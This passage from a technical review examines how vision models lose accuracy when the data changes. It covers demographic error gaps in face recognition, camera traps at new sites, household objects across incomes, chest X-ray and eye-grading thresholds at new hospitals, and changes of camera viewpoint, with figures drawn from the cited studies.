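None of these tests measured the effect of training data directly. The Federation of American Scientists notes that commercial developers generally don't publish details of their training sets, and NIST tests algorithms as programs it can't look inside. If an algorithm makes more errors on West African women, its developer may have trained it on few photographs of them, but the test can't confirm this.

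NIST's documents differ in how strongly they link false positive rates to training data. The NIST slides state that the rates vary because developers have not trained algorithms on diverse data or trained them to equalize those rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary page for the same tests, more cautiously describes under-representation in training as something that can shift a group's scores. The cautious version is easier to defend because the tests don't reveal what the training sets contained.

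Some false non-matches may come from how people are photographed rather than from gaps in the training data. NIST notes that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose pale skin, and that a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people from an angle. Either problem can make a person's new photograph look less like the stored one. Adding more of these people to the training set might help the model match bad photographs more reliably, but adjusting the light or the camera would address the cause.

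The false match gaps are harder to explain by poor image quality, because they also appear in well-lit, high-quality frontal portraits. Poor images can still increase false matches in some systems. Grother shows that a face only 32 pixels wide can get a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's, and that turning the head to one side increases both false matches and false non-matches.

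Grother observes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, unlike many algorithms developed elsewhere. We would expect this if the composition of the training data mattered, because Chinese companies probably train on more Chinese faces. However, those companies may also use Chinese faces to choose thresholds and tune their algorithms, which could also explain the difference.

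As in the robot experiments, the size of the training set has to stay the same while its composition changes. Suppose a dataset has 90,000 photographs of group A and 10,000 of group B. Deleting 80,000 photographs of group A would balance the dataset but shrink it by 80%, so accuracy could fall for both groups. Adding 80,000 photographs of group B would also balance it, but any improvement might come from the extra data. The fair comparison is with a dataset of 50,000 photographs of each group, ideally with the same number of photographs per person.

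Experiments on the demographic makeup of training data have given mixed results. Klare and colleagues found in *Face Recognition Performance: Role of Demographic Information* (2012) that training a face matcher only on people of one ethnicity or age group generally improved its accuracy on that group. This supports the idea that training data matters, although matchers were much simpler then than they are now.

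Balancing the training data by sex did not make face recognition equally accurate for men and women. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 networks on sets with different proportions of men and women. The accuracy gap was smallest when the training set contained more images of men than of women, but that mix did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average. A lack of women in the training data therefore can't fully explain the lower accuracy for women. The hairstyle result from FHIBE suggests another factor.

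*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam et al., 2021) found that training only on African faces produced a smaller gap between racial groups than training on a balanced set. It also found that adding photographs of people already in the training set, instead of new people, could improve accuracy across racial groups. A face matcher has to learn how one person's appearance varies as well as how people differ from each other, and it can learn that variation only from several photographs of the same person.

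Synthetic faces let developers control the mix of groups in a dataset without finding and photographing more people. A developer could, for example, generate the same number of invented people for every group and the same number of images of each person. Anyone who balances a dataset, with real or synthetic faces, still has to measure both kinds of error in each group, because the gap between groups can also shrink when results get worse for the best-served group.

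## New places: wildlife sites, homes and hospitals

A new place can change the background, the objects in view, the camera, and the standard people use to label the images. Most deployments change several of these at once, but a new wildlife camera site changes little except the scene.

### Wildlife cameras

A camera trap stays in one spot and takes photographs whenever heat or motion triggers it, so all its images share a background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used camera traps to measure the effect of place. They picked 20 locations in the American Southwest, a small enough region for the plants and animals to be much the same throughout. They trained a classifier on photographs that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days. They then tested it on odd-numbered days at the same ten locations, and on nine locations absent from the training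 data. (The twentieth camera helped them decide when to stop training.)

| Images | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the background and more than halved the errors, but the error rate at new locations was still over twice the rate at old ones. The background therefore can't be the only problem. Lighting, camera angle and the animals' usual distance from the lens also vary between locations. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so label shift probably doesn't explain the difference.

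Detecting an animal was easier than identifying it. A detector's average precision was about 77% at the training locations and 71% at the new ones. Camera traps often take several frames per trigger, and when the researchers used the most confident detection from each burst, both figures rose to about 85%.

Beery and colleagues also trained on a quarter, a half and all of the cropped images from each training location. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, so the second half of the data added only 0.4 points. Using ten training locations instead of two also made little difference. This second result is harder to reconcile with the robot experiments, where scores kept rising up to 32 environments. Cropping may explain part of the difference, because extra backgrounds matter less when most of the background has been removed. Ten locations may also be too few to show the benefit,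 and the researchers expected the gap to narrow with many more.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using one general detector to find animals everywhere and a separate classifier, which each project trains on its own cropped images, to identify them. When they ran the detector on 4.8 million photographs from Idaho, it did very well in snow, although its training data included no camera-trap images with snow. A condition missing from the training data therefore doesn't always cause a failure. The detector did mistake branches and rocks for animals, and the team reduced these errors by discarding detections that stayed in the same position for many frames.

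### Recent results from camera traps

The networks of 2018 are obsolete, but newer models still lose a lot of accuracy in new places. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, trained models on photographs from the Serengeti in Africa and tested them on the American images from the 2018 study. One of them, the vision-language model CLIP with a small trainable add-on, scored 84.8% on new Serengeti images and 16.2% on the hardest American test.

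The change of place accounts for only part of that drop. The two datasets cover different species, so the model also had to name animals it had not trained on. Training the add-on on Serengeti images made the model less accurate than CLIP alone, which scored 34.7% on the same American test. With the add-on trained at other American locations instead, the model scored 69.1%.

They addressed this by combining each image with a description of the animal written by another model, because a description of stripes or horns should stay the same wherever the animal stands. This raised the score after Serengeti training to 40.0%. The gain depended heavily on the text. The score was 21.3% when the descriptions of each species came from Llama instead of ChatGPT.

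A model loses less performance in a new place if it has already been trained on the region's wildlife. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) took DeepFaune, a classifier that a French consortium trained on European animals, and trained it further on 42,719 cropped images of 28 British classes. He then tested it on 20,212 photographs from a British citizen-science project. Its average score across species was 0.839 out of a maximum of 1. When he used only a tenth of the training crops, the score was 0.838.

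Fergus drew the smaller training sets at random within each class, so they probably still included most of the original sites. The experiment therefore shows that extra images brought no detectable improvement, but it doesn't show what extra sites would have added. The model scored 0.99 on crops from his own archive, but that test is easier because the crops already isolate the animal.

The model made some of its errors on the British test by choosing species that it had learned but that appeared in none of the test photographs. For example, it labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer. A project that knows which species live at a site can rule out such answers without collecting new images.

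Many sites need no local training. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology, at 546 camera traps. They gave it the list of species expected at each camera but did not train it on local images. Accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The model's confidence was only a rough guide to where it would be accurate.

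Training a model on images from the new site can make it less accurate. At 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on everything the camera had recorded so far and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. Ordinary training lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, from an average of 75.8% to 53.2%. One reason is that two species make up about 71% of the images at an average camera, which leaves few examples of the rest. Another is that vegetation, weather and the mix of animals keep changing.

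Changing only a small part of the network and correcting for the imbalance between species raised the average to 82.2%. With training images from later periods as well, the same method averaged 90.4%. Part of the remaining loss therefore comes from change over time at a single location, which affects even cameras with plenty of their own data.

### Household objects in different countries

In homes, the objects themselves can differ. People clean their teeth with plastic brushes in some places and chewing sticks in others, and a photograph labelled "bed" may show a straw mat. Researchers can use Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items, to measure how these differences affect recognition, because it records each family's country and income.

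*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on photographs of 117 kinds of object. The photographs came from an early version of the Dollar Street dataset, which covered 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's top five guesses matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500 a month. It was about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

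One photograph shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems gave "food" as their first guess. For soap in a British bathroom, the guesses included "sink", "toilet" and "soap dispenser", so the surroundings may have helped.

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compared objects in low-income and high-income homes and found that the differences varied by object. Radios differed most in colour and shape, floors in texture and pattern, and kitchen sinks in shape, position and background. No single correction, such as varying the colours of the training images, would cover all these differences.

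DeVries and colleagues point to two likely causes in the training data. Three widely used datasets contained few scenes from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. The people who built them had usually searched the web in English, and the same search in Hindi returned visibly different pictures. A dataset can therefore contain thousands of photographs of weddings or spices that mostly show one country's version of them.

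Dollar Street has since grown to 38,479 images from 63 countries, with household incomes from $27 to $19,671 a month, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025). Coverage is uneven, with 45 images from Canada and 4,704 from India. The GeoDE dataset (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares regions rather than incomes. It covers only 40 kinds of object, which people in six world regions photographed for the project. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) notes that both datasets required manual work or crowdsourcing, which helps explain why they are so much smaller than collections from the web.

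Better models have not closed the income gap. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict which models will do best on unfamiliar images, and checks the predictions on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The models it ranked highest were more accurate for every income group, but they gained more percentage points in richer homes. The gap can widen in this way even if every group improves by the same proportion. If accuracy rises by a tenth, from 60% to 66% in poorer homes and from 70% to 77% in richer ones, the gap grows from 10 points to 11. The test covered only monthly incomes from $210 to $1,841, so it left out the poorest and richest homes in the 2019 comparison.

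Part of the measured gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street groups clay pots, cooler boxes and refrigerators under "refrigerator", so a model that recognizes a clay pot gets no credit. Nwatu and colleagues used language models to name the object in each picture, and found that on average 38% of the images in a topic showed something other than the labeled object. They also described objects by purpose, for example as something used for sleeping, and measured how well CLIP matched these descriptions to the pictures. The gap between high-income and low-income homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points.

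The improvement in that experiment came from a prompt that describes both a straw mat and a sprung mattress, with no change to CLIP itself. Developers who want a model to identify a straw mat as a mat need a label for it as well as photographs. ImageNet's categories include 8 of the 100 rarest objects that Nwatu and colleagues identified, Dollar Street's include 5 and GeoDE's include none.

### Chest X-rays: good ranking, useless threshold

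X-ray models can fail at new hospitals because they rely on hospital markers as shortcuts, or because their decision thresholds no longer suit the scores they produce there.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on X-rays from the NIH and tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding, such as fluid in the lungs (edema) or an enlarged heart, they chose the threshold that worked best on NIH validation images and kept it for the other hospitals.

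The models still ranked patients well. On the eight findings that both NIH and Stanford labelled, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 for one model and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the other. On a slightly different set of findings, the average AUC rose in Hanoi from 0.829 to 0.893 and from 0.817 to 0.886, respectively. The Hanoi labels came from the consensus of five radiologists, whereas the NIH labels came from automated searches of written reports, so cleaner labels may account for the rise.

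The thresholds did much worse. The first model's sensitivity to edema, meaning the share of patients with edema whom it flagged, fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, although its AUC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83. It found one of Stanford's 121 X-rays with edema, and the second model found none. The first model's sensitivity to enlarged hearts fell from 0.409 to 0.136.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose each hospital has four sick patients and six healthy ones, and the model flags anyone with a score of at least 0.5:

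| Hospital | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.24, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10 | 3 sick, 1 healthy |
| New, scores halved | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.07, 0.05 | nobody |
| New, order scrambled | 0.80, 0.45, 0.30, 0.12 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 sick, 2 healthy |

The AUC is the share of sick–healthy pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score. Each hospital has 24 such pairs. At the original hospital, the sick patient scores higher in 23 of them, so the AUC is 0.96. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.96, although the model now flags nobody. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, the model flags the same three sick patients and one healthy patient as before.

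In the case where the scores mix up sick and healthy patients, the AUC is 14/24, or 0.58. The hospital can still catch three of the four sick patients by lowering the threshold to 0.30, but it would also flag three healthy ones, because changing the threshold doesn't change how the patients are ranked.

The edema failure seems to come mostly from the halved scores. If the scores of patients with and without edema followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 would allow a threshold that catches 75% of edema cases and wrongly flags 25% of patients without edema. Chapagai and colleagues therefore recommend re-tuning thresholds on a local sample before a model goes into use.

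It is less clear why the scores fell. About 17% of the Stanford X-rays showed edema, compared with 2% at the NIH. A change in frequency alone can't reduce sensitivity, which depends only on the patients who have the condition, so those patients' X-rays must have received lower scores at Stanford. The beam passed through the patient from front to back in most Stanford X-rays with a recorded view, compared with 38% at the NIH. The hospitals also labelled edema differently. The study does not separate the effects of these differences.

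Sensitivity rose for some other findings. The second model's sensitivity to collapsed lung tissue, for example, was 0.495 at the NIH and 0.700 at Stanford. A hospital therefore can't correct the problem by lowering every threshold by the same amount.

The study mainly tested whether heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image behind a decision, could reveal errors at a new hospital. They added almost nothing. Heatmaps for wrong flags usually highlighted the chest, just as those for correct flags did. The models' confidence was more useful. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

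### Eye photographs: three causes of one drop

Some medical models assign a grade instead of a yes or no, and then several thresholds can be wrong at once. Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *CalibCause*, studied diabetic eye disease, which doctors grade from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). They measured agreement between model and graders with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference in grade) / (average expected by chance)

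Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Errors are squared, so an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one.

The team used 51,310 photographs from three collections. The largest, EyePACS, supplied 35,126 from an American screening programme with many clinics. The rest came from 147 Chinese hospitals and an Indian screening programme. A model trained on all three collections had a kappa of 0.746 on EyePACS test images. When the team left EyePACS out of training, kappa on the same images fell to 0.524.

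That drop of 0.222 has at least three possible causes. Leaving out EyePACS removed about two thirds of the training images. The EyePACS photographs may look different from the others. The EyePACS graders may also set different boundaries between grades, which would be the concept shift described in the first section.

To estimate the effect of grading habits, Sulman and colleagues kept the trained network and changed only how its outputs are converted to grades. Suppose the network gives a probability of 10% to grade 0, 30% to grade 1, 40% to grade 2 and 20% to grade 3. The expected grade is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.7. If the cut-off between grades 1 and 2 is 1.5, the photograph gets grade 2. If local graders are more reluctant to call a case grade 2, the best cut-off might be 1.8, and the same photograph gets grade 1.

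Five grades need four cut-offs. The team fitted them on 200 labelled EyePACS images that were not part of the test, and repeated this with 30 random samples. The table gives the average results:

| Model | Kappa before refitting | Kappa after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, EyePACS left out | 0.524 | 0.597 |
| Version without quality labels, EyePACS left out | 0.533 | 0.621 |
| Plain network, EyePACS left out | 0.547 | 0.565 |
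| Main model, EyePACS included | 0.746 | 0.757 |

For the main model, refitting with 200 images recovered 0.073, or about a third of the loss. In the control (last row), where the training data had included EyePACS, refitting gained only 0.011, so most of the improvement was specific to the unfamiliar source. A clinic can't assume that it will recover a third, because the plain network gained much less and all of these comparisons rest on one held-out source and one training run.

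Sulman and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that grade boundaries differ between sources. This is plausible, but refitting the cut-offs would also correct a shift in scores caused by the photographs. If one camera took darker photographs and this lowered every expected grade by 0.3, new cut-offs would be needed even if the graders agreed perfectly. To tell the two explanations apart, one group of graders would have to regrade photographs from all the sources.

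After refitting, the main model was still 0.160 below the version trained with EyePACS. This gap reflects both the smaller number of training images and the change in appearance. A fair control would be a model trained on an equally small set that included some EyePACS photographs, but the team didn't train one.

The researchers tried to make the network ignore where an image came from. They trained a second network to identify the source from the main network's features, while adjusting the main network's weights to make this harder. This did not help, as kappa on the held-out EyePACS images was 0.524 with this step and 0.543 without it.

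### Photographs that a system rejects

A screening system can also fail by giving no answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses often had to photograph patients in rooms that they could not darken properly, which makes it harder to take good pictures of the retina. Patients with rejected photographs then needed a referral to a specialist, which could mean a long trip.

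This problem would not show up in the accuracy on accepted images. A system that rejects 21% of images and is right on 95% of the rest gives a correct answer for only 75% of all images.

The rejected images also tend to show disease more often. Sulman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of photographs showing disease that needed referral rose as image quality fell, from 17.4% to 27.8% in one dataset and from 28.6% to 81.9% in another. A quality filter therefore tends to exclude the patients who most need attention, and it is safe only if someone examines them another way.

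Developers could train the model on properly labelled photographs from dim rooms so that it can grade more of them. Clinics could also darken the rooms. Some photographs will contain too little detail for any grader to assess, and those patients will need a better photograph or an examination.

### Varied data or local adjustment

More varied training data can prevent losses in performance when a new place changes the image but not the correct answer, as when soap sits on an unfamiliar shelf. In *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected raw heart-scan signals from 13 centres on three continents. They used data from eight centres to develop a model that reconstructs images from shortened scans, and it also worked well at the other five. Reconstruction may be an unusually favourable task, because the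 physics of the scanner constrains the answer and the answer doesn't depend on a grader's judgement.

Varied training data can't determine which answer a particular clinic wants. In the first section, one kind of eye clinic refers patients from grade 2 and the other from grade 3. If a training set has equal numbers of both, a model gets the lowest average loss on a grade 2 photograph by giving a referral score of about 50%. A threshold of 40% would then suit the clinics that refer from grade 2, and a threshold of 60% would suit those that refer from grade 3. Adding more clinics of both kinds wouldn't change this.

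The missed edema cases may belong to both categories. Training on X-rays from many hospitals might have kept the scores steadier. Stanford would still have needed to check the threshold, because edema was about eight times as common there, and that changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

Such a check needs enough positive cases. A random sample of 200 X-rays would include about 34 with edema at Stanford but only 4 at the NIH. With 4 patients, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A hospital where the condition is rare has to search its records for positive cases.

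Refitting a threshold is less risky than retraining the network because it changes only one number per finding. Ordinary retraining lowered accuracy at all 20 camera traps. Refitting, however, does not change how the model ranks patients. If the remaining 0.160 in the eye study comes from how the photographs look, the only way to recover it is to train on images from the new source or similar sources.

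## New camera heights, angles and lenses

A camera in a new position produces different images even if the people and the room stay the same. Many of these differences follow from geometry, so they are easier to predict than a new hospital's labelling habits.

### How the camera angle changes a person's shape

In the simplest model of a camera, an object's size in the image is f × size / d. Here d is the distance to the object, and f is the focal length, which is measured in pixels and is larger for a telephoto lens. Only the part of the size at right angles to the line of sight counts. If a camera looks down at a distant person from an angle θ above the horizontal, the person's height H spans about

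f × H × cos θ / d

pixels in the image. The depth of the body from front to back, D, spans about

f × D × sin θ / d

The following figures are for f = 1,000 pixels, a distance of 10 m, a height of 1.7 m and a shoulder depth of 0.3 m:

| Camera angle above the horizontal | Height in the image | Shoulder depth in the image | Depth as a share of height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 167 pixels | 5 pixels | 3% |
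| 30° | 147 pixels | 15 pixels | 10% |
| 60° | 85 pixels | 26 pixels | 31% |
| 90° (directly overhead) | 0 pixels | 30 pixels | no height visible |

As a camera's downward angle increases from 10° to 60°, a standing person's height in the image halves, while the front-to-back depth of their shoulders appears five times as large. The top of the head comes into view, and the background changes from walls to floor. A detector trained only on images from head height may have learned to recognize people as tall, narrow shapes, but they don't look that way from the ceiling.

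The lens and the distance affect both formulas only through f / d. Doubling both the focal length and the distance therefore leaves the image of a distant person almost unchanged. Close up, distance also changes the relative sizes of parts of the body in the image. A ceiling camera 3 m above the floor, looking straight down at a person 1.7 m tall, is 1.3 m from the top of the head and 3 m from the feet, so an object looks 2.3 times as wide at head height as it does on the floor. From 10 m up, the ratio is only 1.2. Changing the lens doesn't alter this ratio, but installers tend to use wide-angle lenses where the camera has to be close, so lens and distance often change together.

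Fisheye lenses also bend the image, so straight door frames look curved. If a point is at an angle φ from the centre of view, an ordinary lens with focal length f places it f × tan φ from the centre of the image. One common fisheye design places it at f × φ instead, with φ in radians. If f is 1,000 pixels, a point 60° off centre appears 1,047 pixels from the centre of the image rather than 1,732. Grolleau, Chaouch and colleagues (2026) note in *MOO* that a fisheye camera on a barn ceiling records animals from above when they stand underneath it and from a lower angle when they are farther away. One camera can therefore produce many of the viewpoints in the table.

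### Why cropping and flipping don't create the missing view

Developers routinely crop, flip and resize training images at random to add variety without collecting more data. Enlarging the image taken from 10° multiplies the body's height and shoulder depth by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3%, and flipping it left to right doesn't change the ratio either. Squashing the image vertically to about half its height gives the body the correct height for a camera at 60°, 85 pixels, but it also shrinks the shoulder depth to 2.6 pixels, a tenth of what that camera would record.

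Rearranging an image's pixels cannot show the top of a head that the original camera didn't see. Altering images is still useful for other changes, since resizing imitates a change of distance and rotating imitates a crookedly mounted camera.

### Early experiments with rendered objects

Computer graphics let researchers change the viewpoint while keeping everything else the same. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) rendered 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and showed them to Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. When the objects were in ordinary positions, the network identified 83% of the renderings correctly. With random positions and rotations, it recognized the median object only 3% of the time. Many of the random positions were also unusually far away, so rotation can't account for the whole drop. But turning an object 8 to 10 degrees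 from a position the network recognized was typically enough to cause an error.

The network is obsolete, so the 3% figure doesn't describe current models. In a second experiment, more relevant to data collection, Alcorn and colleagues added unusual views of the 30 objects to the training data of another network, AlexNet. Its error on new random views of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but its error on seven objects it had not trained on fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. With so few objects, the network could learn what each one looked like from many sides without learning how such objects look in general.

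In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network needs to see every kind of object from every angle. One of their datasets had 25 combinations of five car models and five ranges of camera angle. They kept five combinations for testing, with each car and each angle range appearing once. They then varied how many of the other 20 they used for training, while keeping the total number of training images the same.

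Training on more combinations of car and viewing angle substantially improved performance on unseen combinations and slightly reduced it on familiar ones. Performance on unseen combinations was also much better when separate networks identified the car and estimated the angle than when one network shared its layers between the two tasks. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, so choosing a design by an ordinary test, which includes only those, would have meant choosing the one that did worse on unseen combinations.

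This experiment supports spreading a fixed number of images over more combinations of object and angle. It doesn't show that a network can handle a new angle, because every angle in the test had appeared in training with a different car.

Luo and Müller (2025) tested new camera angles in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*. They rendered 1,544 objects in four virtual scenes and built four training sets of 185,000 images each, which differed only in how far the camera could move. A network trained on one fixed view was right on 99.3% of new images from that view but only 15.6% of images from unfamiliar views. Widening the range of training views raised accuracy on unfamiliar views to 28.9% and then to 62.2%.

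A network trained on the full range scored 90.3% on the same test, although those views were not really new to it. It scored 93.0% on its own range of views, so training on varied views lowered accuracy by about six percentage points compared with the fixed-view network on its single view.

The fixed-view set had 185,000 images, but its effective sample size was small because it contained 30 nearly identical images of each object in each scene. The test images showed the same objects as the training images, so the experiment provides evidence only about new views of familiar objects.

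### Cattle seen from eight heights

Farmers can use cameras to monitor individual cows, which requires a model to find other images of the same cow in a gallery. Grolleau and colleagues rendered 1,000 cows that differed only in their coat patterns, each from 16 directions and 8 elevations between about −20° and 85°. They trained on 500 cows and tested on the other 500. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% if every image of the right cow ranks ahead of all images of other cows.

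Separate models were trained at each of eight elevations, and each was tested at all eight. Each model did best at its own elevation and worse as the gap between training and test elevations widened. Models trained at high elevations did better at low ones than models trained at low elevations did at high ones. A model trained at all eight elevations did better across the whole range than a model trained at one, but at each elevation it scored lower than the model trained only there, even though it had eight times as many training images.

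They then divided the images into side views, below 30°, and top views, at 30° or above:

| Search image and gallery | Trained on side views | Trained on top views | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side view, side gallery | 42.2% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Top view, top gallery | 16.5% | 99.6% | 93.5% |
| Top view, side gallery | 13.1% | 22.0% | 39.4% |
| Side view, top gallery | 13.0% | 25.0% | 41.6% |

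Even the side-view specialist found only some of the matching side views. A cow's left and right flanks have different patterns, so a photograph of one contains little information about the other, and extra training can't supply it. This matters less to a farmer who needs only one correct match, because the specialist's top-ranked match was correct 99.7% of the time.

Viewing direction mattered as well as camera height. Models trained on images of one flank scored 98% or 99% on side-on views but at most 17% on views from the front or back. Randomly flipping images during training made almost no difference.

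These figures come from one type of network and one three-dimensional model of a cow, with no background. But Grolleau and colleagues also trained networks on the rendered cows before testing them on real photographs. On Cows2021, a dataset of real cows filmed from above, a network scored 9.4% without this training, 13.4% after training on all the rendered views and 32.1% after training on the top views alone. The rendered views were therefore most useful when they matched the real camera's angle. After further training on Cows2021 itself, all three networks scored between 94.0% and 94.4%.

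### More scenes filmed from the same positions

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) comes close to testing whether filming more scenes also prepares a model for new camera positions. Ding left the weights of eight pre-trained vision models unchanged and trained a simple linear readout to estimate the viewing direction from each model's internal features. Every scene contained two objects whose centres stayed at the same two points in the image while the camera moved, so the readout couldn't use their positions to work out the direction.

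The readouts trained on images from six circular camera paths. Ding tested them on four elliptical paths and separated the views near a training camera from those far from any. The table gives the average error for two of the models, where random guessing would give 90°:

| Objects in the scene | PixArt-α, near | PixArt-α, far | DINOv2, near | DINOv2, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spheres | 4.5° | 6.5° | 2.6° | 6.8° |
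| Cylinders | 3.0° | 67.8° | 1.2° | 54.6° |
| Varied shapes, colours, floors and light | 17.1° | 58.5° | 6.5° | 34.3° |
| Scanned household objects | 22.7° | 94.4° | 10.4° | 47.5° |

With spheres, seven of the eight models had errors of 6° to 8° far from the training cameras. A neural network that used only measurements of the spheres and their shadows had an error of 2.4° near the training cameras and 63.4° far from them, so the models' features contain more general information about direction than those measurements do.

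The results were different for cylinders. Ding suggests that the readouts used the visible top of the cylinder, which is a reliable cue on the training paths but also changes with camera height. Every distant test view had a camera height that the readout had not been trained on near that direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of height from that of distance.

Giving each of the 33 varied scenes three new appearances, without moving the cameras, increased the training set to 132 scenes. With PixArt-α, the error fell from 21.3° to 10.6° on familiar paths, but only from 35.9° to 32.0° on new paths. The added scenes helped with new scenes but hardly helped with new camera positions.

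The camera positions were new to the readout, but the pre-trained models' own training images may have included similar views. The study also doesn't measure object recognition, and a model whose features reveal the camera's direction may still misidentify an object seen from that direction.

### Street photographs from many cameras

In real datasets, the camera rarely changes without something else changing too. Padmanaban and Feng (2026), in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, trained a classifier partly on roadside footage from one street in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It was right for 94% of vehicles on that street and 89% in footage from a camera on a bicycle elsewhere. The change of street may account for some of this modest drop. The classifier had more trouble with minivans, declining to label 25.0% of them in the bicycle footage,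 up from 2.4% on the original street.

Xia, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCVL*, studied a larger change. Their task was to work out where a street photograph was taken, and in which direction, by matching it to an aerial image. They trained the same model on three collections:

- KITTI, recorded by one mapping vehicle in Germany
- ZOD, about 238,000 images from cameras on survey vehicles in four countries
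- ZOD plus about 342,000 crowd-sourced photographs from dashboards, bicycles and pedestrians

The tests used crowd-sourced photographs and, separately, ZOD images from areas that the training data did not cover. The table shows average errors:

| Training data | Position, new ZOD areas | Position, crowd-sourced | Direction, crowd-sourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 15.6 m | 16.0 m | 71° |
| ZOD | 7.6 m | 8.6 m | 36° |
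| ZOD and crowd-sourced | 6.7 m | 7.9 m | 26° |

The KITTI model was practically useless here. The camera could be anywhere in a 40 m square at the middle of the aerial image, so always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 15.3 m. On KITTI's roads, the same method is accurate to about 1 m when it is also given the camera's approximate direction.

Adding crowd-sourced photographs improved the results on both tests, even though their recorded locations were less accurate. Xia and colleagues gave these photographs less weight in training to limit the effect of the location errors. The improvement doesn't isolate the effect of camera variety, because the photographs also more than doubled the training set and added new cities. The method also receives each camera's focal length, so its errors on unfamiliar cameras don't show how a model without that information would perform.

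A smaller experiment suggests that a few images from the right kind of camera can reduce error substantially. Xia and colleagues divided the 1,361 crowd-sourced test photographs in two, trained the ZOD model further on one part and tested it on the other. With carefully corrected locations, the average error fell from 8.1 m to 6.9 m. This is a larger reduction than the 0.7 m from adding 342,000 photographs, but the two were measured on different test sets. The photographs in the two parts may also show some of the same streets.

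### Robots trained with fixed and varied cameras

*ARGUS* (Sathua, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) compares ways of preparing a robot arm for new camera positions. For each of four tasks, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations with two fixed cameras and another 100 with both cameras moved after every demonstration. They then tested the trained models ten times with cameras in each of five areas around the table.

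Their own method rebuilds the scene in three dimensions before the robot model sees it. A pre-trained network turns the two camera images into a cloud of points but doesn't know the true scale. If it places the cameras 0.5 units apart and they are really 1.2 m apart, the method multiplies every distance by 2.4. It then renders the points as seen from one fixed imaginary camera, so the robot model always gets roughly the same view. The percentages of successful attempts were:

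| Task | Plain model, fixed cameras | Plain model, varied cameras | Rebuilt view, fixed cameras | Rebuilt view, varied cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | 10% | 10% | 70% | 54% |
| Unfold a towel | 20% | 56% | 90% | 80% |
| Put a brush in a bowl | 16% | 8% | 54% | 52% |
| Stack blocks | 10% | 8% | 74% | 80% |

Varied cameras clearly helped the plain model only with the towel. Results by camera position show a trade-off. In the area where the fixed training cameras had stood, the plain model succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts after training with fixed cameras, but only 6 of 40 after training with varied ones. In the three areas where the fixed-camera model never succeeded, the varied-camera model succeeded in 25 of 120 attempts. Each pair of positions appeared in only one demonstration, so the model probably had too little data to learn both the task and the effect of the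 viewpoint.

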